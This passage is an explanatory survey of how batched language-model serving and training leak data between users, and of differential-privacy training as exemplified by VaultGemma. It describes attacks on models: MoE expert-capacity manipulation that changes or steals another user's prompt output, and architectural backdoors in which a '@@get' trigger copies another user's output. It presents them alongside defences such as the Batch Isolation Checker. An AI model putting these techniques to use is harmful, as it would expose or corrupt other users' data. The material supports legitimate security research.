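If three samples in a batch have the values 1, 2 and 3, batch normalisation turns the 2 into 0. If the 3 changes to 9, the 2 becomes −0.56, although that sample has not changed. Layer normalisation avoids this by taking the mean and standard deviation over the values within a single sample. Developers can also use a fixed mean and standard deviation. Batch-normalised models normally do this after training, with averages saved from the training batches. One user's input then doesn't affect how another's is normalised, but the saved averages, like the parameters, still depend on all the training data.

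With dynamic quantisation, the samples in a batch share a range instead of a mean. Quantisation speeds up a model by rounding its values to a small set of levels, and dynamic quantisation sets those levels from the values present in the batch. With 256 levels between 0 and 2.55, the step is 0.01 and a value of 0.34 is unchanged. If another sample in the batch contains the value 25.5, the step grows to 0.1 and 0.34 becomes 0.3. Using a separate range for each sample, or a range fixed in advance, removes this dependence.

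Expert routing can let one sample in a batch affect the output for another. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them based on its content. Many implementations limit how many tokens an expert can process per batch. When an expert is full, the model drops further tokens or sends them elsewhere. Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2024 with Mixtral-8×7B, an open model with eight experts per layer. They put the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=" last in a batch of eight prompts and limited each expert to 38 of the batch's 96 tokens. By changing tokens in the other seven prompts, they filled one expert so that it could not process a token from the last prompt. This changed the model's most likely answer from "2" to "1".

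Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, and the attack failed on the unmodified model. Removing the limit is a complete fix but wastes memory and computation. Shuffling the batch or raising the limit also defeated the attack in tests, but neither guarantees protection.

In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used the same competition to read another user's text. They studied expert-choice routing, which gives each expert the tokens that score highest for it across the whole batch. The attacker fills an expert until one place remains, then submits a guess at the victim's next token. If the guess is right, the two tokens have equal scores and their order in the batch decides which one gets the place. The attacker therefore sends the batch twice, in different orders, and checks whether the routing of the guess changes.

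The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words from the first two layers of a Mixtral model altered to use expert-choice routing. The attacker needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch and repeated access to batches containing the same secret. The researchers also rounded the router's weights to produce ties. Letting each token go to its preferred experts, with no capacity limit, removes the competition that the attack depends on.

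### Documents packed into one sequence

Language models usually train on sequences of a fixed length, and programs often pack several short documents into one sequence to avoid filling it with blanks. Attention, the operation that lets each token draw on other tokens, can then carry information between documents. The usual causal mask blocks only later positions. If a three-token document comes before a two-token document, the last token can draw on all five positions. A document mask adds a condition:

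token t may use token u only if u ≤ t and doc(u) = doc(t).

The last token then draws on two positions. The program should also skip the prediction at the boundary, where the model would otherwise predict the start of one document from the end of another.

Even a correct mask may not keep samples apart, because the arithmetic in other layers can mix tokens. *Beyond Accuracy* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied fast matrix multiplication, which saves work by multiplying sums of rows and then subtracting the unwanted terms. In a language model, the rows belong to different tokens. The subtraction removes the unwanted terms completely in exact arithmetic, but may not after rounding. Suppose a program keeps two significant digits, and it adds another token's value to 3.4 and then subtracts it. If the other value is 10, the sum rounds to 13 and the result is 3. If it is 98, the sum rounds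 to 100 and the result is 2.

Xie and colleagues packed two requests into one pass through a model, blocked attention between them, and changed only the text of the second request. They tested two fast 8-bit methods of their own and an existing one, FalconGEMM. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the answer to the first request changed on 39.6% to 51.8% of 164 factual questions. In at least 99.4% of cases, one could identify which of 32 candidate texts the second request contained from the five most likely next tokens for the first request and their rounded log probabilities. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss most of these changes, because replacing the second request changed whether an answer was correct on only 4.3% to 9.8% of questions across the models tested.

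A standard 8-bit method that scales each token's row separately showed no such changes. Xie and colleagues also built a fast version that rounds each row separately to whole numbers, mixes and cancels those numbers exactly, and rescales them only at the end. It gives the same result as ordinary 8-bit integer multiplication but uses 49 block multiplications instead of 64. Their experiments used models that were already trained, but a training run with the faulty arithmetic would presumably mix packed documents in the same way.

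### Losses that compare samples

Some training methods mix samples on purpose, in the loss. Contrastive training teaches a model to match related items, such as pictures and captions. If sᵢⱼ is the model's similarity score for picture i and caption j, a common loss for picture i is

ℓᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ),

usually with the scores divided by a constant. The other captions in the batch act as negatives, examples of captions that don't belong to the picture. If a picture scores 2 with its own caption and 0 with two others, its loss is 0.24. If one of the others changes to a caption that also scores 2, the loss rises to 0.76, and the model learns to push the picture away from a caption that someone else supplied.

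A mask can't remove this dependence without removing the comparison the model learns from. Developers can instead take the negatives from a fixed public collection, or from data with the same owner as the picture.

The gradient of such a loss doesn't split into independent terms, one for each sample. *SRATTA* (2023), which studies attacks on models that several parties train together, deals with the same problem in the Cox loss. This loss is used to predict how long patients will survive, and it compares each patient's predicted risk with the predicted risks of other patients in the batch.

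Some reinforcement-learning methods for language models score each answer against a group of answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a grader gives answer i a reward rᵢ. The program then computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and makes answers with a positive A more likely. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer has A = 1.73. If another answer also earns a reward of 1, the original correct answer's A falls to 1.00, although its text and reward are unchanged.

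A baseline computed without the other answers, such as a constant or an estimate from a separate model, removes this dependence. The dependence remains if the program subtracts the average of only the other answers' rewards. If all the answers respond to one person's prompt, a guarantee can treat the whole group as a single unit, so mixing within the group may not matter. If the program also rescales rewards across the batch, different people's prompts affect one another.

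### The Batch Isolation Checker

Developers can check for mixing by replacing one sample in a batch and seeing whether the outputs for the others change. *torchtest2* (2026) automates this for models written in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. It catches normalisation over the batch, including when a model still uses batch statistics after training, and programming errors such as a reshaping step that moves values between samples. It can miss mixing that occurs only with inputs the test doesn't try.

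Küchler and colleagues built backdoors that change a model's architecture rather than its training data, and that ordinary tests would be very unlikely to reveal. In one, a prompt that begins with "@@get" makes the model copy another user's output into the attacker's response. This backdoor and another that overwrites a victim's output together add 19 operators to the more than 4,000 in Google's Gemma-2B, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. They also made models repeat a user's prompt, which worked in 88% to 100% of trials on three models at the most effective layers.

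In their threat model, an adversary can alter a model before deployment, for example as an employee or as someone who converts an open model to another format and republishes it. The adversary then sends requests containing the trigger and hopes to share a batch with other users. They assume that the server assembles batches and returns outputs correctly, and that the compiler translates the model faithfully. A user's position in the batch must reveal nothing useful, and any data stored between runs must stay separate. The sizes of inputs and outputs are not protected.

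As a defence, Küchler and colleagues wrote the Batch Isolation Checker, which tries to prove non-interference between the users in a batch before anyone deploys the model. It reads the model's computation graph, which lists the operators (such as additions and matrix multiplications) and the arrays of numbers that pass between them. The checker numbers the users and gives each array a shadow array of the same shape. Each shadow entry is an ownership label showing whose input could have affected the corresponding value.

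A full label would list every user involved, which is expensive for large batches. The checker stores only the smallest and largest user numbers. Inputs from user 1 start with the label (1, 1) and inputs from user 2 with (2, 2), while fixed weights have the neutral label (+∞, −∞). When an operator combines two values, it combines their labels by the rule

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d)).

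Multiplying a value from user 1 by a weight leaves its label unchanged:

(1, 1) ⋆ (+∞, −∞) = (min(1, +∞), max(1, −∞)) = (1, 1).

Adding a value from user 2 gives

(1, 1) ⋆ (2, 2) = (min(1, 2), max(1, 2)) = (1, 2).

The two numbers now differ, so the value may depend on more than one user, and the checker flags it if it reaches an output. Combining it with a value from user 3 gives (1, 3). That label no longer includes user 2, but the checker only has to detect that several users are involved. Later steps can't make the two numbers equal again, because the minimum never rises and the maximum never falls.

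The table shows two users' inputs passing through a small model that doubles each one and then divides by the largest value in the batch, much as dynamic quantisation does.

| Step | User 1's value | User 1's label | User 2's value | User 2's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | (1, 1) | 5 | (2, 2) |
| Multiply by the weight 2 | 6 | (1, 1) | 10 | (2, 2) |
| Divide by the batch maximum | 0.6 | (1, 2) | 1.0 | (1, 2) |

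The maximum is 10, which came from user 2, but its label is (1, 2) because finding it required looking at both values. Other operators have their own rules. For example, an operator that rearranges values rearranges their labels in the same way. An extra marker identifies random values. If a random number determines which position to copy, the checker must allow for every position that could be copied.

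At the end, the checker compares each output's label with the expected one. User 1's output may depend only on user 1 and fixed parameters. An output labelled (2, 2) in user 1's position also fails, because the one user it depends on is user 2. If all outputs pass, no user's input can have affected another user's output through the graph.

The rule can raise false alarms because it ignores cancellation. In exact arithmetic, (x₁ + x₂) − x₂ always equals x₁, but its label is (1, 2). The safe integer method in *Beyond Accuracy* relies on such cancellation. Xie and colleagues prove that if a multiplication method keeps later rows out of the intermediate products used to compute an earlier row's output, it needs as many multiplications as the classical method. Checking intermediate labels alone therefore couldn't certify a method that uses fewer multiplications, so they instead prove that the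 final result is exact.

### What the checker found and missed

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from 519 repositories on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The files used ONNX, a standard format for computation graphs. The checker proved 361 files free of leakage between users and found leakage in 269. The leaks came from an operator called DynamicQuantizeLinear, which computes one range across the whole batch. They appear to be unintentional, and the researchers think they may be difficult to exploit.

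The other 1,050 files received neither result. To get a verdict, a file had to pass ONNX's validity check, and its arrays all had to have definite sizes once the researchers had fixed the input dimensions. The researchers also had to establish that the model used batching and which dimension held the batch, and the checker needed a rule for every operator in the graph. Failing any of these requirements is not evidence of whether a file leaks. Among the 630 files with a verdict, 43% leaked, but this is a poor estimate of how common the problem is, because some files were versions of the same model and the researchers had deliberately included 8-bit versions, which are more likely to use dynamic quantisation.

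Each proof applies to one set of input sizes. A backdoor might activate only at other sizes, so an operator would need to check every version in use. This is practical, since checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a 32-processor cloud machine. The checker can't handle models whose array sizes depend on the data, or that build their graph only as the program runs.

The proof also doesn't cover the programs, called kernels, that carry out each operator on a GPU. The graph may show an ordinary matrix multiplication while the kernel uses fast arithmetic that mixes rows. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) documents released kernels whose result for one sample changes with the surrounding batch, for example because they divide the work differently or switch to another algorithm. Changing the order of additions can change how a computer rounds the total. Kernels that keep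 this order constant prevent batch size from changing the result, but as Xie and colleagues note, they don't by themselves stop a fast multiplication from adding in values from another request.

*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks which user owns which data while the model is running, which also protects against a compromised server. In the paper's example, an attacker changes the server so that it uses the first user's stored data for everyone. Alice and Bob each introduce themselves, and both receive the reply "Hello, Alice!" The checker wouldn't catch this, because it assumes the server works correctly. In GIFT, a small trusted program checks each kernel before it runs and blocks it if it would mix two users' data. Developers prepare ownership rules for the kernels in advance, partly by hand, and the current library covers 29 kernel families.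 The system reduces throughput by 4% to 10.7%, depending on the configuration.

Neither system covers timing. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a request of 10,000 tokens took 8.0 milliseconds per output token when served alone, 11.1 when it shared a batch with one request of 128,000 tokens, and 14.4 when it shared with two. A user may therefore learn something about other requests from the delay, even if those requests have no effect on the text of the answer.

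### What a proof could cover in training

Küchler and colleagues checked finished models, so extending their method to training is an inference rather than a tested result. It seems possible in principle, because a program computes gradients with another series of operators, working backwards from the loss. For a linear layer, sample i's gradient for the weights is

gᵢ = Σₜ δᵢₜᵀ xᵢₜ,

where xᵢₜ is the layer's input at token t, and δᵢₜ is the gradient of the sample's loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. If neither the model nor the loss mixes samples, both have the label (i, i), and so does gᵢ. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses this independence to recover every sample's gradient from a single backward pass, in models without batch normalisation.

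Summing the gradients of B samples gives the label (1, B). This mixing lets all the samples train the same parameters, so the final check would have to come just before it. At that point, the gradient in position i should depend only on sample i and the current parameters. The check would also have to come before any division by the total number of tokens in the batch, because that division makes the length of one document affect the weight given to another.

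*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) explains that standard libraries such as PyTorch normally return one gradient averaged over the batch rather than these separate gradients. Developers who use differential privacy already need separate gradients to clip each one, so they could add such a check more easily. They also have reason to check their code, because a tool described in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) found bugs in major differential-privacy libraries. The tool inspects a program's internal state to verify claims about how much one person's data can change a result.

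A proof of this kind would cover one training step at a time, because it treats the current parameters as neutral. After the first update, those parameters depend on every sample in the first batch. In the ten-point fit, the first sample's gradient after one update is −1.23 when the tenth sample is (10, 20) and −1.43 when it is (10, 0).

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) measured this kind of dependence in a small network trained on 10,000 data points. The researchers divided the points into batches of 64 and kept the same batches throughout training. The network's outputs depended more strongly on each other for samples from the same batch than for samples from different batches, and the gap widened as training continued.

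## Limiting each sample's influence with differential privacy

Once a training program has a separate gradient for every sample, it can limit how far each sample moves the shared parameters. The usual method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) developed into a practical way to train neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. They limit each sample's influence at every training step. They rejected adding noise only once, to the finished parameters, because it is rarely possible to calculate how strongly those parameters depend on one sample, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model.

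Their guarantee holds against an attacker who can read all the model's parameters, knows the training procedure and may even control every other sample.

### Clipping and noise

One step of DP-SGD works as follows:

1. The program picks a batch at random, including each of the N training samples independently with probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each sample in the batch.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly C, which is called clipping.
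4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds random noise to the sum, with a separate draw for each parameter from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. It divides the result by the expected batch size, B = qN, and moves the parameters a small step against it.

In symbols, with ‖gᵢ‖ for the length of a gradient and z for noise with standard deviation 1,

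ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C)

w ← w − η · (Σ ḡᵢ + σC·z) / B.

In the ten-point fit, the gradients at w = 0 range from −2 for the first sample to −200 for the tenth. Clipping with C = 10 shrinks the last eight to −10. The original data still lead to w = 2, because every gradient is zero there. When the tenth sample changes to (10, 0), the fit with clipping but no noise settles at about 1.965, compared with 1.48 without clipping, and the prediction at x = 3 falls only from 6 to 5.89. No value of y in the tenth sample can move the fit more than about 0.035 away from 2.

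The program has to clip each sample's gradient before adding the gradients together, because a clipped average can still consist mostly of one sample's gradient. Developers often clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and clipping the batch's average is usually enough for those purposes.

Even with clipping, an observer who knows the other nine samples can learn something about the tenth sample's y from the fitted w. Adding noise to the sum makes this harder. Adding or removing one sample moves the sum by at most C, while the noise has a standard deviation of σC. The observer sees one draw from one of two overlapping bell curves, whose centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. At σ = 4 that is a quarter of a standard deviation, so a single draw reveals little about which curve it came from. In a model with many parameters, the same comparison applies along the direction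 of the sample's gradient.

This argument assumes that a sample affects only its own gradient. With batch normalisation, a sample also affects the gradients of other samples in its batch, so the sum can move by much more than C even though each gradient stays within the limit.

### Accounting for many steps

Abadi and colleagues quote a standard formula for the noise that makes one step private when the observer knows who is in the batch:

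σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 9.7. Choosing the batch at random strengthens the guarantee, because a sample outside the batch has no effect on that step and the observer doesn't know which samples were chosen. If each sample has a 1% chance of selection, ε for the step falls from 0.5 to about 0.0065.

Training takes many steps, and an observer could combine the evidence from all of them. Simply adding 0.0065 over 10,000 steps gives ε = 65, which is worthless as a guarantee. The true cost is much lower because every step uses fresh noise, which sometimes makes the sample's presence look more likely and sometimes less, so the misleading evidence partly cancels. The privacy loss measures this evidence for a particular outcome:

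c = ln( Pr[outcome | D] / Pr[outcome | D′] ).

Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which puts a bound on ln E[e^(λc)] for a range of values of λ (E stands for the average over the noise). The bounds for separate steps add up, and the total converts into an ε for any chosen δ. When q is small and σ is well above 1, the result is roughly

ε ≈ (q/σ) · √(2T ln(1/δ)),

where T is the number of steps. The cost grows with the square root of T, so all 10,000 steps together have an ε of about 0.5. For a run with σ = 4 and the same q, T and δ, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε = 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method. Both figures describe the same training run, since better accounting proves a stronger guarantee without changing the model.

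### Why private models are smaller

Noise that hides individual samples also obscures what the model should learn from the batch as a whole. Across n parameters, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about

σC√n / B.

The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C, whatever the size of the model. A larger model therefore has more noise for the same maximum signal, and a larger batch has less. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, studied this trade-off using σ/B, which they call the noise-batch ratio. They trained versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 levels of noise. They used the results to predict the best combination of model size, batch size and number of steps for a given ε, number of contributors and amount of computation.

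With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private model needs roughly 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, whereas the usual recommendation is 20. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio still resembled the one for ε = 1 more than the one for training without noise.

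More computation also stops helping at some point. With 100 million contributors and ε = 1, the gains ended at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. The approximate formula for ε suggests why. Replacing q with B/N and rearranging gives

σ/B ≈ √(2T ln(1/δ)) / (Nε).

The right-hand side doesn't contain the batch size, B. Once batches are large enough for the formula to apply, a larger batch also raises each sample's chance of selection, so σ has to rise in proportion and the noise-batch ratio stays the same. Only more contributors, a larger ε or fewer steps can reduce this ratio. McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a private model with one billion parameters could require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. They contrast this with an estimate of about 20 billion parameters and 2 billion samples for ordinary training.

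The experiments behind these scaling laws all used batches of 1,024 samples. The researchers inferred the effect of larger batches by assuming that performance depends on batch size and ε mainly through the noise-batch ratio. Google tested a revised version of the laws when it trained a differentially private model with about one billion parameters, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

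### The numbers behind VaultGemma

That model was VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives its training settings. The last three rows of the table are calculated from those settings, assuming exactly one billion parameters.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected batch size, B | 517,989 sequences |
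| Noise multiplier, σ | 0.614 |
| Training steps, T | 100,000 |
| ε | at most 2 |
| δ | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Most that one sequence can move the averaged gradient | C/517,989, or about 0.0000019C |
| Standard deviation of the noise in each parameter | about 0.0000012C |
| Length of the noise across all parameters | about 0.04C |

The noise protects a sequence less than its length suggests. It is about 19,000 times as long as the largest possible contribution from one sequence, but an observer who knows the sequence's gradient can look only along that direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.614 times the largest contribution. If the odds are even to begin with, this observer could correctly say whether a sequence with a gradient of length C was in a particular batch about 79% of the time.

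VaultGemma therefore depends heavily on random sampling. If its sequences came from the whole 13-trillion-token dataset, there were about 12.7 billion of them. Each had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering any given batch and entered about four of the 100,000 batches on average, but the observer doesn't know which ones. The approximate formula for ε doesn't work at such a low σ, so Sinha and colleagues used a numerical accountant that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss.

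The huge batch keeps the noise from overwhelming the signal. With the same σ and a batch of 1,024, the noise would be about 19C long, or 19 times the longest possible average gradient. Google trained on 2,048 chips, each processing four sequences at a time, and combined 64 of these rounds for each update. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, or 53,000 per parameter.

### A guarantee for 1,024 tokens

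VaultGemma's privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The program splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together. It also draws some documents more than once, up to seven times, but fewer than three times for most sources. Sinha and colleagues treat repeated sequences as separate units.

Under group privacy, the formal guarantee weakens quickly as the number of related sequences grows. For a secret that appears in seven sequences, ε rises to 14 and the permitted ratio of probabilities to about 1.2 million. A document of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences even if the program draws it only once, which gives ε = 20 and a ratio of about 485 million. Actual influence may be much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large influence. The guarantee weakens in the same way when one attacker supplies many poisoned documents.

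Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that VaultGemma essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. This lets the model provide useful common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but it may also reveal a private phone number that several websites have copied.

A user-level guarantee handles repetition better. The program groups samples by contributor, chooses contributors at random, and clips each person's combined gradient. One person's long documents and repeated statements then count as a single unit, although the guarantee doesn't cover copies in other people's data. Sinha and McKenna prefer this approach when data can be clearly linked to users, which is usually not the case for a collection of web pages.

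User-level protection also needs data from many people. The N in the rearranged formula becomes the number of contributors, so if ten billion sequences came from ten million people, the same ε would require a noise-batch ratio about a thousand times higher. Averaging many samples from each person would partly offset this by giving a more accurate gradient for that person.

### What VaultGemma learned

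Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of about the same size and with the largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
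| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. VaultGemma was clearly worse than GPT-2 on HellaSwag but better on TriviaQA. Gemma 3 also has a newer design than VaultGemma and a different training recipe, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between them.

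One would expect the gap in general knowledge from a method that suppresses rarely repeated facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined what private models write when they lack a fact. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles, then split the text into claims and checked each one against the real article. VaultGemma was less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models.

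They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training cutoff. For articles about AI products, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 seems to have taught it almost nothing about these products. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, which can make false statements more likely. Private models learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data, and at stricter privacy settings they didn't learn it even at the highest frequencies tested. Perplexity didn't reveal the problem, because on science articles private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary model but made more false claims.

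### What VaultGemma memorised

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma and several ordinary Gemma models for memorisation, using about a million samples from the training data. They gave each model 50 tokens from a sample and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with at most 10% of the tokens changed. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested.

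This test provides little evidence about repeated text, because most randomly chosen samples probably occur only once. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public training corpus. They chose passages whose first half is always followed by the same text in that corpus. Given the first half, VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2's to 13.6%.

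The two results are compatible. Five copies of a passage weaken the guarantee from ε = 2 to ε = 10, and copies on other websites may weaken it further. However, Diwan and colleagues couldn't check which passages were in VaultGemma's training data. Gemma 2 2B also has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much DP-SGD helped.

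### Fine-tuning on private data

VaultGemma still seems to be the largest openly released language model pretrained with differential privacy. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) describes the software used to train it and reports that Google has used the same software to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. Fine-tuning is much easier to do privately because the model already has general skills and needs to learn less from the protected data.

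Pretraining can make differentially private image classifiers much more accurate. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) collects published results. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier trained from scratch reached 82.5% accuracy at ε = 8, while one pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection reached 96.7% at ε = 1. On ImageNet, accuracy was 39.2% at ε = 8 without pretraining and 81.7% at ε = 4 after ordinary pretraining on about 300 million other images.

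*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) applies private fine-tuning to code completion. It starts with Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model that the software company JetBrains had trained on public code, and fine-tunes it on the company's internal Kotlin code. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which trains fewer parameters, so the total noise is smaller for the same σ. With σ = 0.27, the final ε was about 30.

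| Model | Text overlap (ChrF++) | Score from a language-model judge | Longest matching run of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |
| Private fine-tuning | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |

The private model kept about 92% of the improvement in text overlap and 70% to 73% of the improvement on the other two measures. Grigorenko and colleagues call the differences between the two fine-tuned models statistically insignificant. That is plausible for text overlap, but the gaps on the other measures are several times larger than the reported margins of error.

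In a membership inference test of privacy, the attack's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random training sample higher than a random other sample, fell from 0.901 to 0.606. Guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC is an average, the attack could still identify a few samples with high confidence, and at ε = 30 the formal bound allows one sample to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of about ten trillion.

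The private model also trained on only 80,000 samples, because training stopped when it had used up its ε, while the ordinary model trained on 8 million. The private model did impressively well with so little data, but the comparison can't separate the effect of DP-SGD from the effect of less training. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) is better suited to this because it compares ordinary, clipping-only and private training with the same number of passes over the data, learning rate and batch size for each model.

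### Auditing a claimed ε

A proof of differential privacy covers an idealised procedure, and the actual program may differ from it. To test a program, an auditor plants a sample, often called a canary, and trains models with and without it. An attacker then guesses which models saw the canary. As Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, explain, the guarantee limits how good such guesses can be:

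e^ε · FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of models without the canary that the attacker wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of models with the canary that the attacker misses. The inequality also holds with the two rates exchanged. At ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the models without the canary can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of the models with it. If the attacker instead flags 50% of the models with it, the claim that ε = 2 is false, and the true ε is at least ln(0.5/0.01), about 3.9.

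An audit can disprove a claimed ε but can't prove it, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. The number of training runs also limits how large a lower bound on ε the audit can establish. Even if an attacker makes no mistakes on 1,000 models trained with the sample and 1,000 trained without it, its true error rates could still be about 0.3%, so the audit shows only that ε is at least about 5.8.

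Training a large language model thousands of times to audit it is impractical. Auditors can instead use a single run, toss a coin to decide whether to include each of many canaries, and count how many tosses the attacker guesses correctly. At ε = 2, the chance of guessing any one toss correctly is at most about 88%, ignoring δ. Auditors can also inspect individual updates, which contain much more information than the final model's answers. For example, they can give a canary a gradient of length C in a direction that no other sample uses, then look for it in that direction. JAX-Privacy includes tools that compute auditing measures at each training step, according to Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*.

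VaultGemma's memorisation test was not an audit in this sense. It didn't compare models trained with and without chosen samples, so it can't confirm that ε is at most 2.

### Errors in implementation

Some errors concern how programs draw batches. The accounting normally assumes that each sample enters the batch independently, but shuffling the data and cutting it into equal parts is faster. Abadi and colleagues describe using this faster method in practice but assume independent selection in their analysis. Google also started with uniform batches for VaultGemma, then changed to independent selection, which gives the best guarantee for the least noise. Independent selection produces batches of varying size, so the program pads or trims them to a fixed size, and the accounting includes the effect of trimming.

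Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the standard analysis covers the noisy sum but overlooks a later step, in which many programs divide that sum by a number that depends on the size of the batch or dataset. Adding one sample changes this number slightly and so changes the scale of the noise, which an observer can estimate by looking at many parameters. Wang and colleagues audited four published methods, three of which use Meta's Opacus library, on small image datasets and found that all four leaked more than their claimed guarantees allow. Earlier audits had found no violations, but according to Wang and colleagues they mostly tested versions without this division.

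The problem should normally be much smaller for large datasets. If the program divides by the expected batch size, one extra sample among N changes the scale of the noise by about one part in N. If the model has a billion parameters, an observer can measure that scale in one step to within about one part in 45,000. This could reveal a sample in a dataset of a few thousand, but one step would reveal almost nothing about a sample among billions. Wang and colleagues warn that recent versions of Opacus may still fall short with large datasets, because they round the expected batch size down to a whole number, so one extra sample can occasionally change the divisor by 1.

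Dividing by a number fixed in advance avoids the issue, because an observer who undoes the division learns nothing new. VaultGemma's analysis compares the dataset with a copy that replaces one sequence with a blank. Both have the same number of sequences, so the expected batch size is also the same.

Random-number generation can also fail. Computers can represent only certain fractions, so the textbook way of generating Laplace noise, an alternative to normally distributed noise, leaves gaps among the values it can produce. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe how these gaps can break the privacy guarantee after a few queries. Even sound components may be hard to combine correctly. *JAX-Privacy* points out that a correct implementation requires close coordination between parts that ordinary training libraries keep loosely connected, which makes private training harder to build and audit.

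Claims about accuracy also need checking. Bao and Bindschaedler tested eleven recent techniques for improving the accuracy of private image classifiers. They reproduced results consistent with all eleven papers, but only seven techniques fully delivered the claimed improvements with other datasets or models. Some of the papers had reported a single training run, which is risky because each run contains so much random noise. Repeating runs is slow, because one pass over the data takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as with ordinary training.

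### Pretraining data without protection

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. A model may already have memorised personal information during ordinary pretraining, and applying DP-SGD afterwards doesn't erase it. Sinha and colleagues, citing work by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. The risk is greater when developers publish the parameters, since anyone can then study them. McKenna and colleagues note that much pretraining text comes from the internet without its writers' explicit consent, so reproducing it can cause harm even though it is public.

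Defenders of private fine-tuning can reply that the guarantee is still valid for the data it covers. JetBrains wanted to protect its internal code, and anyone could already study the public code that Mellum had learned from. Privately fine-tuning a published model doesn't expose its pretraining data any further. Private fine-tuning also produces much better models than private training from scratch, as the image results show, and a company that rejected it might train without any protection.

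This reply depends on the protected data being absent from the pretraining data. Ramesh and colleagues note that overlap invalidates the guarantee and makes private fine-tuning look more effective than it is, so they tested articles written after GPT-J's cutoff date. A company often can't check for overlap because many developers don't publish their pretraining data.

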